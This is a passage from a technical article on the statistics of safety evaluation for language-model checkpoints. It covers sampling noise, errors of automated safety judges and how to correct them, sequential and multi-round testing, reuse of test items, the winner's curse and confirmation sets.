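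For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority verdict of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. When Larsen held the temperature fixed and compared a single answer with the majority of five, agreement fell from 98.7% at temperature 0 to 90.3% at temperature 1.0. These figures are slightly too high because the single answer also counts towards the majority.

Many of the mismatches behind the 92.5% figure cancel out, because some single answers are worse than the majority verdict and others are better. A failure rate based on single answers therefore need not be wrong by 7.5 percentage points. At a given temperature, the average of single answers is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. Testing at temperature 0 would reduce the noise, but if the released model runs at 1.0, it would measure a different failure rate from the one users experience.

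### Why a majority verdict is a different target

Larsen recommends collecting at least three answers per prompt, and using majority voting when the stakes are high. Voting gives a steadier verdict on each prompt, but the share of prompts with a bad majority verdict is not the failure rate.

Suppose a test has 1,000 prompts. Checkpoint A fails each of 100 prompts 40% of the time, checkpoint B fails 20 prompts every time, and neither fails any others. A's failure rate is 4% and B's is 2%. If the majority of five answers decides whether a checkpoint passes a prompt, A appears to fail 3.2% of the prompts. With 21 answers, A appears to fail only 1.7% and looks safer than B, although it produces twice as many failures. Adding more answers makes the error worse, because A becomes more likely to get a majority of passes on each of the 100 prompts it sometimes fails.

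Prompts with mid-range failure probabilities are not rare. In Larsen's data, copyright requests got the least stable answers. For 89% of them, fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label. A developer who takes several answers per prompt should therefore average the verdicts, which doesn't change the quantity being estimated.

Another rule counts an item as failed if any of $k$ answers is harmful. This is the safety counterpart of Pass@k, which counts a question as solved if any of $k$ answers is right. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses Pass@k to steady the scores of training checkpoints. The any-harmful-answer rule is suitable when attackers can keep trying. With five attempts per prompt, A would fail on 9.2% of the prompts and B still on 2%. The developer should choose the target based on how people will use the model, not on which score is least noisy.

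### How a judge's mistakes shrink the gap

Two numbers describe a judge's accuracy. *Sensitivity* (Se) is the probability that it flags an answer that really is a failure, and *specificity* (Sp) is the probability that it passes an acceptable one. If the true failure rate is $p$, the judge flags a share $\text{Se}\cdot p$ of all answers correctly and a share $(1-\text{Sp})(1-p)$ by mistake. The observed rate $r$ is the sum:

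$$r=(1-\text{Sp})+(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)\,p.$$

If the judge is equally accurate on checkpoints A and B, the false alarms largely cancel in the comparison and

$$r_A-r_B=(\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1)(p_A-p_B).$$

The multiplier is *Youden's J*. For a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, it is 0.85. Failure rates of 2% and 4% then appear as 6.7% and 8.4%, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.7. The noise also grows, because the observed rates are higher. For twenty checkpoints with separate items, the conservative calculation now gives

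$$n=\frac{5.097^2\,(0.067\times0.933+0.084\times0.916)}{0.017^2}\approx12{,}500$$

items per checkpoint, compared with about 3,770 for a perfect judge. The order of the checkpoints doesn't change, so MCB still protects the safest one, but the test loses power.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed rates | Items per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 2.0% and 4.0% | 3,770 |
| 90% | 100% | 1.8% and 3.6% | 4,200 |
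| 50% | 100% | 1.0% and 2.0% | 7,660 |
| 100% | 95% | 6.9% and 8.8% | 10,400 |
| 90% | 95% | 6.7% and 8.4% | 12,500 |

False alarms increase the required sample size more than missed failures do. A judge that misses half the failures but never flags an acceptable answer requires fewer items than one that catches every failure but wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable answers. Acceptable answers are so common that even a small error rate on them produces many false alarms. In 1,000 answers from the checkpoint that fails 2% of the time, the judge in the last row flags 67, and only 18 of those are failures. At true rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, using the same judge would raise the requirement from 38,800 items per checkpoint to about 895,000.

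### When the judge is harder on one checkpoint

A judge may also be less accurate on one checkpoint's style. Suppose A fails 2% of the time and B fails 4%, and the judge catches 90% of the failures of both. A refuses harmful requests with long explanations that mention the dangerous topic, and the judge mistakes 8% of its acceptable answers for failures. B refuses in one sentence, and the judge wrongly flags only 3%. The observed rates are

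$$r_A=0.90\times0.02+0.08\times0.98=9.6\%,\qquad r_B=0.90\times0.04+0.03\times0.96=6.5\%.$$

The safer checkpoint, A, now looks about 50% worse. With 1,000 separate items per checkpoint, a one-sided test at the 5% level has an 83% chance of discarding A. With 10,000 items it is almost certain to discard it, because the larger test measures the wrong difference more precisely.

Much smaller differences in the judge's accuracy can also reverse the order of A and B. If its specificity is 95% for B, a specificity below about 93.3% for A reverses the order. With failure rates of 0.2% and 0.4%, a difference in specificity of less than 0.2 percentage points is enough.

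### Measured errors of safety judges

Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four openly available safety judges on 50 harmful and 50 safe answers that people had labelled. They then had a language model rewrite the answers in other styles and asked people to label them again. The new human labels agreed with the old ones at least 99% of the time, but the judges were less consistent:

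| Judge | Sensitivity, original | Specificity, original | Sensitivity, storytelling | Specificity, storytelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 88% | 78% | 64% | 86% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 90% | 30% | 96% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 96% | 88% | 98% | 82% |
| WildGuard | 98% | 88% | 88% | 94% |

If one checkpoint failed 2% of the time in the original style, another failed 4% of the time in a storytelling style, and these rates held for both, three of the four judges would rank the second as safer. HarmBench's judge, for example, would flag 23% of the first checkpoint's answers and 16% of the second's. Each rate is based on only 50 answers, so the figures are rough, but the changes between styles are far larger than those that can reverse a ranking.

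*SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio-language models refuse harmful requests, compared a judge with people who labelled 500 answers without knowing the model, the defence or the judge's verdict. The judge caught 183 of 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, a specificity of 86%. The paper concludes that its reported failure rates are upper limits and that its method's benefit is, if anything, underestimated. The second conclusion holds only if the judge is about equally accurate with and without the defence. If the defence changed how the model phrased its refusals, the number of false alarms could have changed too.

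Judges do worse on answers to jailbreaks. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that one judge had flagged as harmful, drawn from four models under five attack methods. People considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four other judges did little better than chance. Accuracy also depended on the model. With direct requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's judge ranged from 45% on answers from Llama-3.1-8B to 58% on those from Gemma-27B. The sample excluded every answer that the first judge had passed, so these figures are a poor guide to accuracy on ordinary refusals. But mistaken verdicts can change a ranking. In one comparison, the attack with the highest success rate had the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms.

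Larsen had no human labels, but compared two judges on the same 35,005 answers. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% of them as full compliance and Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3%. Claude also sometimes labelled identical answers differently, more often for Qwen 2.5 than for the Llama model being tested. Among prompts to which a model gave exactly the same answer five times at temperature 0, Claude's labels varied on 9 of 154 for Qwen and 1 of 643 for Llama.

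### Using several judges

If three judges each had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and made their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them would have a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 99%. The test would then need about 4,900 items per checkpoint instead of 12,500. (Voting among judges on one answer is unlike voting among answers to one prompt, because each answer has a single correct verdict.)

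Real judges tend to make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which its judges agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong. When all the other judges were wrong about an answer, the remaining one was right at most about 30% of the time.

Using several judges can still make a score less dependent on any one judge. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judges rate 141 answers from four models on a safety benchmark. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. Variation between repeats of the same judgement accounted for under 0.5%. Messing projects that using three judges and three prompt wordings would cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times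 the cost. The benefit may be smaller when choosing a checkpoint, because strictness that affects every checkpoint equally cancels out in the comparison.

### Correcting the verdicts with human labels

The standard correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves the formula for the observed rate to recover the true one:

$$\hat p=\frac{\hat r+\text{Sp}-1}{\text{Se}+\text{Sp}-1}.$$

Correcting for the judge's mistakes brings an observed rate of 6.7% back to 2%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from answers labelled by both people and the judge, and widen the confidence interval to allow for errors in those estimates.

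When failures are rare, a small error in the judge's estimated specificity can greatly change the corrected failure rate. If the developer believes that the specificity is 94% when it is really 95%, the corrected rate is 0.8% instead of 2%. Estimating the specificity to within half a percentage point takes about 7,300 human labels of acceptable answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether a failure rate is below a limit, also reports a large loss of power from having to estimate the judge's error rates. By the formula of Lee and colleagues, when the failure rate is 2%, correcting the verdicts of a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity works better than using the same human labels to measure the rate directly only if both are at least about 98%.

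Applying one correction to every checkpoint also can't help choose between them. It subtracts the same amount from every observed rate and divides by the same number, so the order stays the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example using biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but one judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. A shared correction increased the false deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval entirely below zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful.

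Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and checking whether the two values differ. This check is useful, but a judge's error rates can differ between models even when J is the same. For example, a judge with 90% sensitivity and 92% specificity on one checkpoint, and 85% and 97% on another, has a J of 0.82 on both, but its false alarm rate is 8% on the first and 3% on the second. The developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately.

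A more robust approach is to have people label a random subsample of each checkpoint's answers, whether or not the judge flagged them. The developer then adds the average difference between the human and judge verdicts in the subsample to the judge's rate on the full test. This *prediction-powered* estimate doesn't require the judge to be equally accurate on every checkpoint. A refined version gives a poor judge less weight. In Fiedler's example, it correctly put Gemma ahead, though by 13 to 15 points.

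The subsample has to be large. For the twenty checkpoints and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, even the refined version needs about 2,580 human labels per checkpoint, assuming unlimited judge verdicts. The test needs 3,770 without a judge.

Having people check every flagged answer takes much less work because it removes all the false alarms. With 90% sensitivity, the test then needs 4,200 items per checkpoint, and people read about 280 answers from the safest checkpoint and 350 from each of the others. Checking also restores the correct order in the example of the long and short refusals, where the rates become 1.8% for A and 3.6% for B.

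The remaining danger is that the judge misses a larger share of one checkpoint's failures than of another's. If the true failure rates are 2% and 4%, the judge would reverse their order only if its sensitivity on the worse checkpoint were less than half its sensitivity on the safer one. None of the four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested changed that much in sensitivity between the original and storytelling styles. But the sensitivity of HarmBench's judge fell from 88% to 64%, which would be just enough to reverse rates of 3% and 4%. Labelling a random sample of unflagged answers can reveal a large difference in missed failures but not a small one, because 1,000 unflagged answers contain only about two failures when the failure rate is 2% and the sensitivity is 90%. Lowering the judge's threshold, so that it flags more answers for people to check, will probably find more of the missed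 failures for the same effort.

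## Testing in rounds and reusing test items

The calculations so far assume a single test in which every checkpoint answers the same number of items. A developer can instead test in rounds and drop the worst checkpoints along the way. A checkpoint that fails 15% of the time will look bad after a few hundred items, and testing it further wastes answers. Developers also reuse old items when they train a new checkpoint, rerun the old test and compare the scores. Planned rounds need only a small change to MCB, but rerunning a test on checkpoints that its earlier results helped to create can invalidate the guarantee.

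### A screening round and a final round

The simplest plan has two rounds and gives each of them half of the 5% error level:

1. Run all the checkpoints on a first set of items, and discard the worse ones by MCB at the 2.5% level.
2. Run the survivors on fresh items, and apply MCB to the new results, again at the 2.5% level.

The developer risks dropping the safest checkpoint in each round. That risk is at most 2.5% per round, so the total is at most 5%. The first round determines which checkpoints enter the second, but the second uses fresh test items, so its random errors are independent of the first round's. The developer therefore needs to correct the second round's comparisons only for the number of checkpoints that remain.

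In the earlier example of twenty checkpoints tested on shared items, the safest fails 2% of items. Each of the others fails 4%, including three-quarters of the items that the safest fails. A single round needs 1,920 items, or 38,400 answers, for an 80% chance of discarding all nineteen worse checkpoints.

Now suppose the first of two rounds has 1,000 items. With nineteen rivals and a 2.5% error level, the critical value is 3.01, and each worse checkpoint has about a 75% chance of being discarded. On average, about five of the nineteen will survive along with the safest. For $s$ survivors, the second round needs

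$$n_2=\big(z_{0.025/(s-1)}+z_{0.2/(s-1)}\big)^2\,\frac{0.0296}{0.02^2}$$

fresh items to keep the 80% power, where 0.0296 is the variance of a difference on one item.

| Survivors, including the safest | Items in the second round | Total answers | Compared with a single round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 580 | 21,200 | −45% |
| 3 | 920 | 22,800 | −41% |
| 6 | 1,390 | 28,300 | −26% |
| 10 | 1,690 | 36,900 | −4% |
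| 20 | 2,090 | 61,800 | +61% |

With six survivors, two rounds take about a quarter fewer answers than one, but the developer has to write 2,390 items instead of 1,920. Screening is therefore most useful when answers are expensive, such as when each item is a long task for an agent. It works best when many checkpoints are much worse than the safest, and it wastes effort if more than about ten of the twenty survive.

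The developer could also combine the items from both rounds in the final comparison. But luck in the first round affects which checkpoints survive, so the final comparison would still have to correct for all nineteen original rivals, and the developer would have to fix the size of the second round in advance. With six survivors, this version needs 2,090 items in total and about 26,500 answers, slightly fewer than 28,300. Using only fresh items also lets the developer train a new checkpoint in response to the first round and enter it in the second, counting it as one more rival.

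### Checking the results as they arrive

Some developers will want to look at the results after every batch and stop once the answer is clear, but doing this with an ordinary test raises the chance of a false alarm. If two checkpoints are equally safe and the developer runs a one-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 17%. With unlimited batches, a false alarm is eventually certain. Stopping because the money has run out doesn't raise the chance of a false alarm, provided that the results didn't affect the spending. If the developer plans only a few looks, they can divide the error level among them.

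Best-arm identification, a machine-learning problem related to MCB, deals with continual checking. *Covariance Adaptive Best Arm Identification* (2023) describes its two main forms. In the *fixed-budget* form, the algorithm must pick a winner after a set number of answers. In the *fixed-confidence* form, it keeps testing until it can pick a winner with a stated risk of error. One way to do this is to eliminate candidates as evidence against them builds up. De Heide traces this idea to a procedure Paulson published in 1964, and notes that Hsu and Edwards wrote about sequential MCB in 1983.

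Elimination is valid at any stopping time if each test is *anytime-valid*, meaning that its chance of *ever* rejecting a true hypothesis is at most 5%. As in ordinary MCB, the developer doesn't have to divide the 5% among the checkpoints.

Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, construct such tests from a gambling argument. A gambler who bets on a coin that is fair or biased the wrong way can't expect to make money. By a 1939 result called Ville's inequality, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by $1/\alpha$ is at most $\alpha$. For twenty checkpoints on shared items, a simple version would work like this:

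1. For checkpoint $r$ and each of its rivals, start with an imaginary dollar.
2. At each discordant item, bet two-thirds of the current money that $r$ is the one that failed. If it did, the money grows to 5/3 of what it was. If the rival failed, it shrinks to a third.
3. Discard $r$ as soon as the money against any rival reaches $19/0.05=380$ dollars.

If $r$ is the safest, each discordant item has at most a 50% chance of counting against it, so each bet is fair or unfavourable. The risk of ever reaching 380 dollars is at most 1 in 380 for each rival, and the risk of reaching it for any of the nineteen is at most 5%.

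In the example, when a worse checkpoint and the safest one disagree on an item, the worse one is the one that fails five times out of six. A worse checkpoint is eliminated after about 850 items on average. Continuing until only the safest checkpoint is left takes roughly 18,000 answers, less than half as many as the single round. Betting two-thirds is ideal for these failure rates, and a developer who bet only a third would need about 1,180 items to eliminate a typical worse checkpoint. Being able to stop at any time is a disadvantage when there are few failures, because this test needs at least twelve discordant items to discard a checkpoint, compared with nine for the exact test in a single round.

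The items must come in random order. Arnold and colleagues describe a forecaster who is the best on every day except Sunday. A test for consistent superiority will eliminate this forecaster, although it is the best on average. A developer who ran all the cybersecurity items first could discard a checkpoint that is weak on cybersecurity but the safest overall. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) instead tracks each category separately and combines the results with fixed weights. It guarantees a limit on the risk of ever wrongly naming a system as the best, no matter when the developer checks the results.

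The guarantee in *Exploration in the Limit* (2026) is weaker because it holds only approximately, and only after an initial "burn-in" period. This may be enough for common failures, but with a failure rate of 0.2%, the first 500 items contain only one failure on average.

Elimination also can't finish if two checkpoints are equally safe. Best-arm algorithms usually assume a single best candidate, and without one they may run indefinitely. The developer should set a maximum number of items and, on reaching it, report the remaining checkpoints as the retained set.

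### Spending more answers on the best candidates

A fixed-budget algorithm can find the best model with fewer answers by concentrating on the leaders. *Valid Best-Model Identification for LLM Evaluation via Low-Rank Factorization* (Tolochinsky, Tenzer and Romano, 2026) gives the example of a leaderboard for AI agents, where comparing nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. The paper's method, PULSE, repeatedly picks the model that could plausibly have the highest score and runs it on another batch of items. Since models tend to succeed on similar items, PULSE also predicts missing results from the pattern of earlier ones. It then corrects the predictions with real results, so bad predictions make the estimates noisier but don't bias them. In tests with up to 2,200 models, PULSE needed up to 46% fewer answers than a standard algorithm to find the best model 95% of the time.

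However, the "best" model here is the one that would score highest if every model answered every item on the benchmark. If the benchmark has 2,000 items, PULSE predicts the result of a complete test on those items. That result depends partly on which items happened to be included, so the developer would still need to use MCB to allow for this chance variation before calling a checkpoint the safest in general.

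Rare failures also give an adaptive algorithm little information. A checkpoint with a 0.2% failure rate has an 82% chance of passing all of its first 100 items, so most candidates will be tied when the algorithm has to start choosing among them.

Stopping early doesn't remove the winner's curse. *Mixture Martingales Revisited with Applications to Sequential Tests and Confidence Intervals* (2018) points out that a valid rule for stopping and naming the best candidate doesn't guarantee valid confidence intervals. Shorter tests also inflate the winner's result more. De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, show that when candidates are equally good, about half of the lead the winner gains by luck over the full test comes from the first quarter of the observations. A test that stops there has half the lead but only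 a quarter of the items, so the error in the winner's rate is twice as large as in the full test.

### When new checkpoints depend on old results

Testing twenty saved checkpoints on the same 2,000 items is harmless reuse, and MCB already corrects for it. *The Leaderboard Lottery* applies MCB to public rankings of language models, using resampled items. On data modelled on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the top-ranked model was truly the best between 0% and 58% of the time, depending on the task. The sets of models that MCB retained included the best model at least 95% of the time, but each set held between 8 and 35 models.

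Testing a new checkpoint on the same items is a problem if the developer used the earlier results to make it. The proof of MCB relies on a 95% probability that the safest checkpoint doesn't, by chance, look worse than any rival by more than the margin. This probability comes from drawing the items at random while the checkpoints stay fixed. If the developer builds a checkpoint after seeing the results, the items are no longer a random sample for that checkpoint.

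In an extreme case, the leading checkpoint fails 40 of 2,000 items, and the developer trains it to pass exactly those 40 prompts without changing anything else about it. The new version has no failures on the test, and all 40 discordant items count against the old one. If both were equally safe and the items were fresh, the chance of this would be about one in a trillion. Any of the methods above would therefore discard the old version, even though the two will fail about equally often on new items.

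Using only the scores can also mislead. Suppose a developer tries a change to the training data and keeps it if the measured failure rate falls. The change actually raises the true failure rate by 0.5 percentage points, and the measured difference has a standard error of 0.5 points. The developer will keep the change 16% of the time. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) calculates that, in cases like this, the measured benefit of an accepted change is too high by about 1.53 standard errors on average. When the developer keeps this harmful change, it will therefore appear to lower the failure rate by about 0.26 points on average. Over a long series of such decisions, the measured failure rate can fall while the true rate rises.

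Blum and Hardt (2015) explain in *The Ladder* why the usual correction fails. Bonferroni's inequality adds up the risks for all the candidates, which is easy for a fixed list of twenty. But if each new candidate depends on earlier scores, the sum must include every candidate the developer might have made if the scores had been different. These possibilities form a tree that branches at every reported score.

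The tree grows very quickly. A checkpoint tested on $n$ items can fail any number of them from 0 to $n$, so there are $n+1$ possible scores. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, put the number of possible candidates after $k$ rounds at up to $(n+1)^{k-1}$. With 2,000 items, the third checkpoint could be any of about four million, and every further round multiplies the possibilities by 2,001. A Bonferroni correction for four million comparisons has a critical value of about 5.6, twice the 2.79 for twenty checkpoints. In the worst case, the error in the scores grows with $\sqrt{k}$ instead of $\sqrt{\ln k}$, which makes it nearly five times as large for 100 candidates.

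Choosing among checkpoints that already exist is a less serious problem. Suppose the developer saved 100 checkpoints, tested twenty, and then used the results to decide which others to test on the same items. No result influenced the training of any of the 100, so a correction for all 4,950 possible pairs is enough. This correction raises the critical value to about 4.3, which means many more test items are needed, but the value can at least be calculated.

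### Evidence that reuse is often less harmful

Reusing real tests has done much less harm than the worst case would. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* covers more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where participants submit repeatedly and are ranked publicly on one test, while a separate test decides the final ranking. It found surprisingly little sign that participants had adapted to the public test.

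Mania and colleagues attribute part of this durability to similarity between models. They compared 66 image classifiers and found that, on average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Similar models tend to get lucky on the same images, so testing another one adds little to the chance of choosing a model because it was lucky. They calculated that a test of 50,000 images can measure the accuracy of about 257,000 independent models, all to within one percentage point, or about four times as many models with this much similarity. The 1,235 checkpoints they examined from a search over training settings were also much more alike than chance would explain.

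This is only partly reassuring for safety tests. Kaggle participants usually see a score, while safety developers often read the failures and train against them. Accuracy to within one percentage point is also much less useful when the failure rate is 2%. The checkpoint trained on the 40 prompts its predecessor failed agrees with that predecessor on 98% of the items. Its measured failure rate is nevertheless zero, so the error equals its entire true failure rate.

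### The effective number of candidates

The same reasoning applies to the winner's curse when the candidates are fixed. Suppose all the checkpoints are equally safe, and the noise in their scores has the same correlation $\rho$ for every pair. The shared noise moves all the scores together, so it doesn't affect which checkpoint wins. Only the remaining noise biases the winner's score, so the bias is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times as large as for independent candidates.

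In the first section's example of twenty checkpoints with 3% failure rates, the winner appeared to fail 2.0% of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, it would appear to fail 2.3% of the time, which is about what we would expect from the best of six or seven independent checkpoints. This equivalent number of independent checkpoints is called the *effective number*, and with a correlation of 0.9 it would be two.

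*The Winner's Curse in LLM Pipeline Selection* (2026) estimates this number for prompts instead of checkpoints. The study tested two small language models on three text-classification tasks, with many prompts for each. For pools of 105 to 111 prompts, two estimation methods gave an effective number of roughly 1.5 to 3.5. The winner's curse was still large. When the study picked the best of 100 prompts using 100 items, the winner's measured accuracy was up to 8.8 percentage points too high.

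The paper's results are consistent with those of Mania and colleagues, although it describes the correlation between prompts as inflating this bias, which seems to contradict them. A correction that treated all the prompts as independent overshot so badly that it was worse than no correction, while one based on the effective number did much better. A simple calculation also supports this. At 70% accuracy, the best of 100 independent, equally good prompts would look about 11.5 points too good on 100 items, well above 8.8. Correlation can therefore reduce the bias and still leave it large, especially in a small test.

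The effective number is only a rough summary. On 100 items, the standard error of a prompt's accuracy is at most 5 points, so the measured accuracy of the best of three or four independent, equally good prompts would be too high by at most about 5 points on average. A bias of 8.8 points would require about sixteen such prompts. A few shared factors may account for most of the noise, while many small differences between prompts still raise the top score substantially.

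These figures shouldn't be applied directly to checkpoints. Because answers are partly random, the correlation between checkpoints may be only about 0.5, and twenty of them would then behave more like six or seven candidates than two. Failures are also rarer than classification errors, so the bias will usually be smaller in percentage points but can be larger relative to the failure rate. The effective number was 2% to 4% of the pool for prompts written by a language model, but 14% to 24% for handwritten or paraphrased ones. It may well differ just as much between checkpoints from neighbouring training steps and checkpoints from separate runs.

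The study's method is more useful to a developer than its numbers. The study recorded every prompt's result on every item in a table, then repeatedly drew small samples of items, chose the best-scoring prompt on each sample and compared its score there with its accuracy on the remaining items. On all three tasks, this reproduced the bias measured in a real prompt search. A developer with a complete table of verdicts can do the same for checkpoints without generating any new answers.

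De la Pena and colleagues prove that the winner's lucky lead is greatest when all the candidates are equally good. In practice, the lead usually reflects both luck and real differences. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) examined sixteen versions of one configuration that differed only in their random seed. Their true accuracies spanned 2.4 points, but most of the winner's apparent gain was still luck.

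### Correcting the winner's score without new items

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) shows how to correct the winner's score using only the results that selected it. The winner had to beat the runner-up, so the paper's *conditional* method estimates the winner's true rate as the rate that would make the observed score typical among scores low enough to win.

In the earlier example, five checkpoints were each tested on their own 1,000 items, and A had 22 failures while B, the next best, had 31. The conditional estimate of A's failure rate is 2.2%, almost the same as the raw rate, because A probably didn't need much luck to win. But if B had failed 23 items instead of 31, the estimate for A would jump to about 3.6%. When two candidates are nearly tied, one of them winning tells us very little about its true rate, and the method becomes erratic.

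A *projection* interval is steadier. It is wide enough to cover the true rates of all the candidates at once, including whichever one wins. For twenty checkpoints, the simple version uses 3.02 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. In the example with twenty equal checkpoints, this widens the winner's interval from 1.1%–2.9% to about 0.7%–3.3%, which includes the true rate of 3%. But the interval stays wide even when the winner is far ahead. Andrews and colleagues therefore recommend a *hybrid* that behaves like the conditional method when there is a clear leader and limits the width when there isn't.

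These corrections can be large. When Andrews and colleagues applied them to an experiment on charitable giving, the corrected estimates for the best treatment fell below the ordinary confidence interval. The method needs no new answers, but it assumes roughly normal scores, a good estimate of their covariance and a known selection rule. It suits a developer who picks the checkpoint with the fewest failures from a fixed list, but not one who reads the transcripts and chooses by judgement, or who trains new checkpoints on the failures. The normal approximation is also poor when the chosen checkpoint has only two or three failures.

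### Splitting the items repeatedly

A developer can also use one part of the items to select the winner and the rest to measure its failure rate. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compared corrections in simulations and found that splitting the items this way almost eliminates the bias but leaves fewer items for each step. When one candidate was far ahead, the uncorrected score was often more accurate overall.

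*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a repeated version called SIREN. It starts with a frozen shortlist of candidates and a pool of items that were not used in the search for them. In the paper's experiments, SIREN split the full pool in half ten times. Each time, it weighted the candidates by their scores on one half, then calculated the weighted average of their scores on the other half. It then averaged the ten results. The confidence interval comes from a bootstrap over the items and accounts for the uncertainty in the weights.

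SIREN was tested on mathematics and law questions with eleven open-weight models and two methods of searching for prompts. On average, the highest observed score was 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points above the reference value, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference value was the expected score under SIREN's own weighting rule, so part of the highest score's gap comes from measuring a different quantity, as the paper acknowledges.

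For checkpoints, the difference could be serious. SIREN's default rule gives each candidate a weight proportional to $e^{\text{score}}$, where the score runs from 0 to 1. If one checkpoint passes 98% of the time and nineteen pass 96%, the safest gets only 5.1% of the weight. SIREN would report a failure rate of about 3.9%, close to the average of all twenty, but the developer wants the safest checkpoint's rate, which is 2%. A sharper rule would put more weight on the top candidate, but the method's theory requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores. When the researchers always picked the top candidate, coverage of the 95% intervals fell to 89.8% when candidates were nearly tied.

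SIREN needs little computation, but every shortlisted checkpoint has to answer every item in the pool. A developer who releases only one checkpoint can probably learn more by collecting the same total number of answers from that checkpoint alone.

### Limiting what the developer learns from a test

Other methods allow the developer to keep training new checkpoints, but restrict access to the test. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposes a program called Thresholdout. The developer works freely on an open set of items, and the program compares each result with the result on a hidden set. If the two agree, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else. If they disagree, it returns a value with random noise added. The developer can check an enormous number of results this way, provided that the two sets disagree only a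 limited number of times.

The Ladder is a simpler method, in which the program reports a new score only if it beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. If the step is one percentage point and the best failure rate so far is 5%, the program still reports 5% for a checkpoint with a measured rate of 4.3%. The developer therefore can't build on small lucky improvements, and the tree of possible checkpoints stays much smaller. Blum and Hardt prove that the error grows only slowly with the number of submissions. In a real Kaggle competition, the Ladder's ranking was very close to the ordinary one.

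However, their guarantee is far too weak for rare failures. With twenty checkpoints and 2,000 items, even the best step size ensures only that the reported failure rate is within about 24 percentage points of the lowest true rate, at 95% confidence. The bound allows for a developer who exploits the test as aggressively as possible, so typical errors should be much smaller. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) gives a randomised version whose guarantee improves faster as the test grows, but that guarantee is still too weak for rare failures.

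For a safety team, the greater drawback of hidden test items may be that the developer can't read the failures to find out what went wrong, because somebody else has to hold the items. One solution is to keep an open set for diagnosis and a hidden set for choosing between checkpoints.

### A confirmation set

The simplest and most dependable remedy is to reserve some test items as a *confirmation set*. The developer chooses a checkpoint by any method, freezes it, and only then runs it on the reserved items. Because those items weren't used to choose the checkpoint, the winner's curse doesn't affect the new score, even if the developer spent months training against the old test.

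Only one checkpoint has to answer the confirmation set. If it fails 2% of the time, 3,000 answers are enough to estimate its failure rate to within about half a percentage point at 95% confidence, compared with the 38,400 answers needed to choose among the twenty checkpoints. Writing the items may cost more than running them, since they must come from the same population as the situations of interest and must not have been used in training. New requests placed in old jailbreak templates are not really fresh if the developer has already trained against those templates.

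The reserved items also can't be reused for the next candidate if the confirmed failure rate is disappointing and the developer returns to training or tries the runner-up. The result has influenced the next choice, so the items have become part of the selection test. A developer who expects several attempts should therefore divide the reserved items into batches at the start and open one batch for each attempt.

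## From the safest candidate to one that is safe enough

MCB compares checkpoints only with each other, so every checkpoint in a retained set may fail too often to be released. In the first worked example, the retained checkpoints A, B and C failed 2.2%, 3.1% and 3.8% of their items. If the developer's limit is 1%, none of them looks acceptable, and comparing them more precisely won't help. The developer also needs to compare each checkpoint with a fixed standard.

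MLCommons, a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, uses both kinds of comparison to grade systems on its AILuminate safety test. A system earns "Very Good" if it gives fewer than half as many violating responses as a reference system. If the reference failed 6% of the time, the system would need a failure rate below 3%. Only "Excellent" has an absolute standard, a failure rate below 0.1%. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) applies the same scale to systems under attack.

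A fixed standard also reverses the burden of proof. MCB keeps a checkpoint unless the data show that it is worse than another, whereas a checkpoint passes a fixed standard only if the data show that it meets the standard. With 20 items per checkpoint, a developer using MCB would keep almost every candidate but couldn't show that any of them meets a 1% limit.

### What a test without failures proves

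A checkpoint with failure rate $p$ passes all $n$ independent items with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a rate of 0.30% and 1,000 items, that is 5%. If a checkpoint has no failures in 1,000 items, the developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.30%. The *rule of three* approximates this upper limit as $3/n$.

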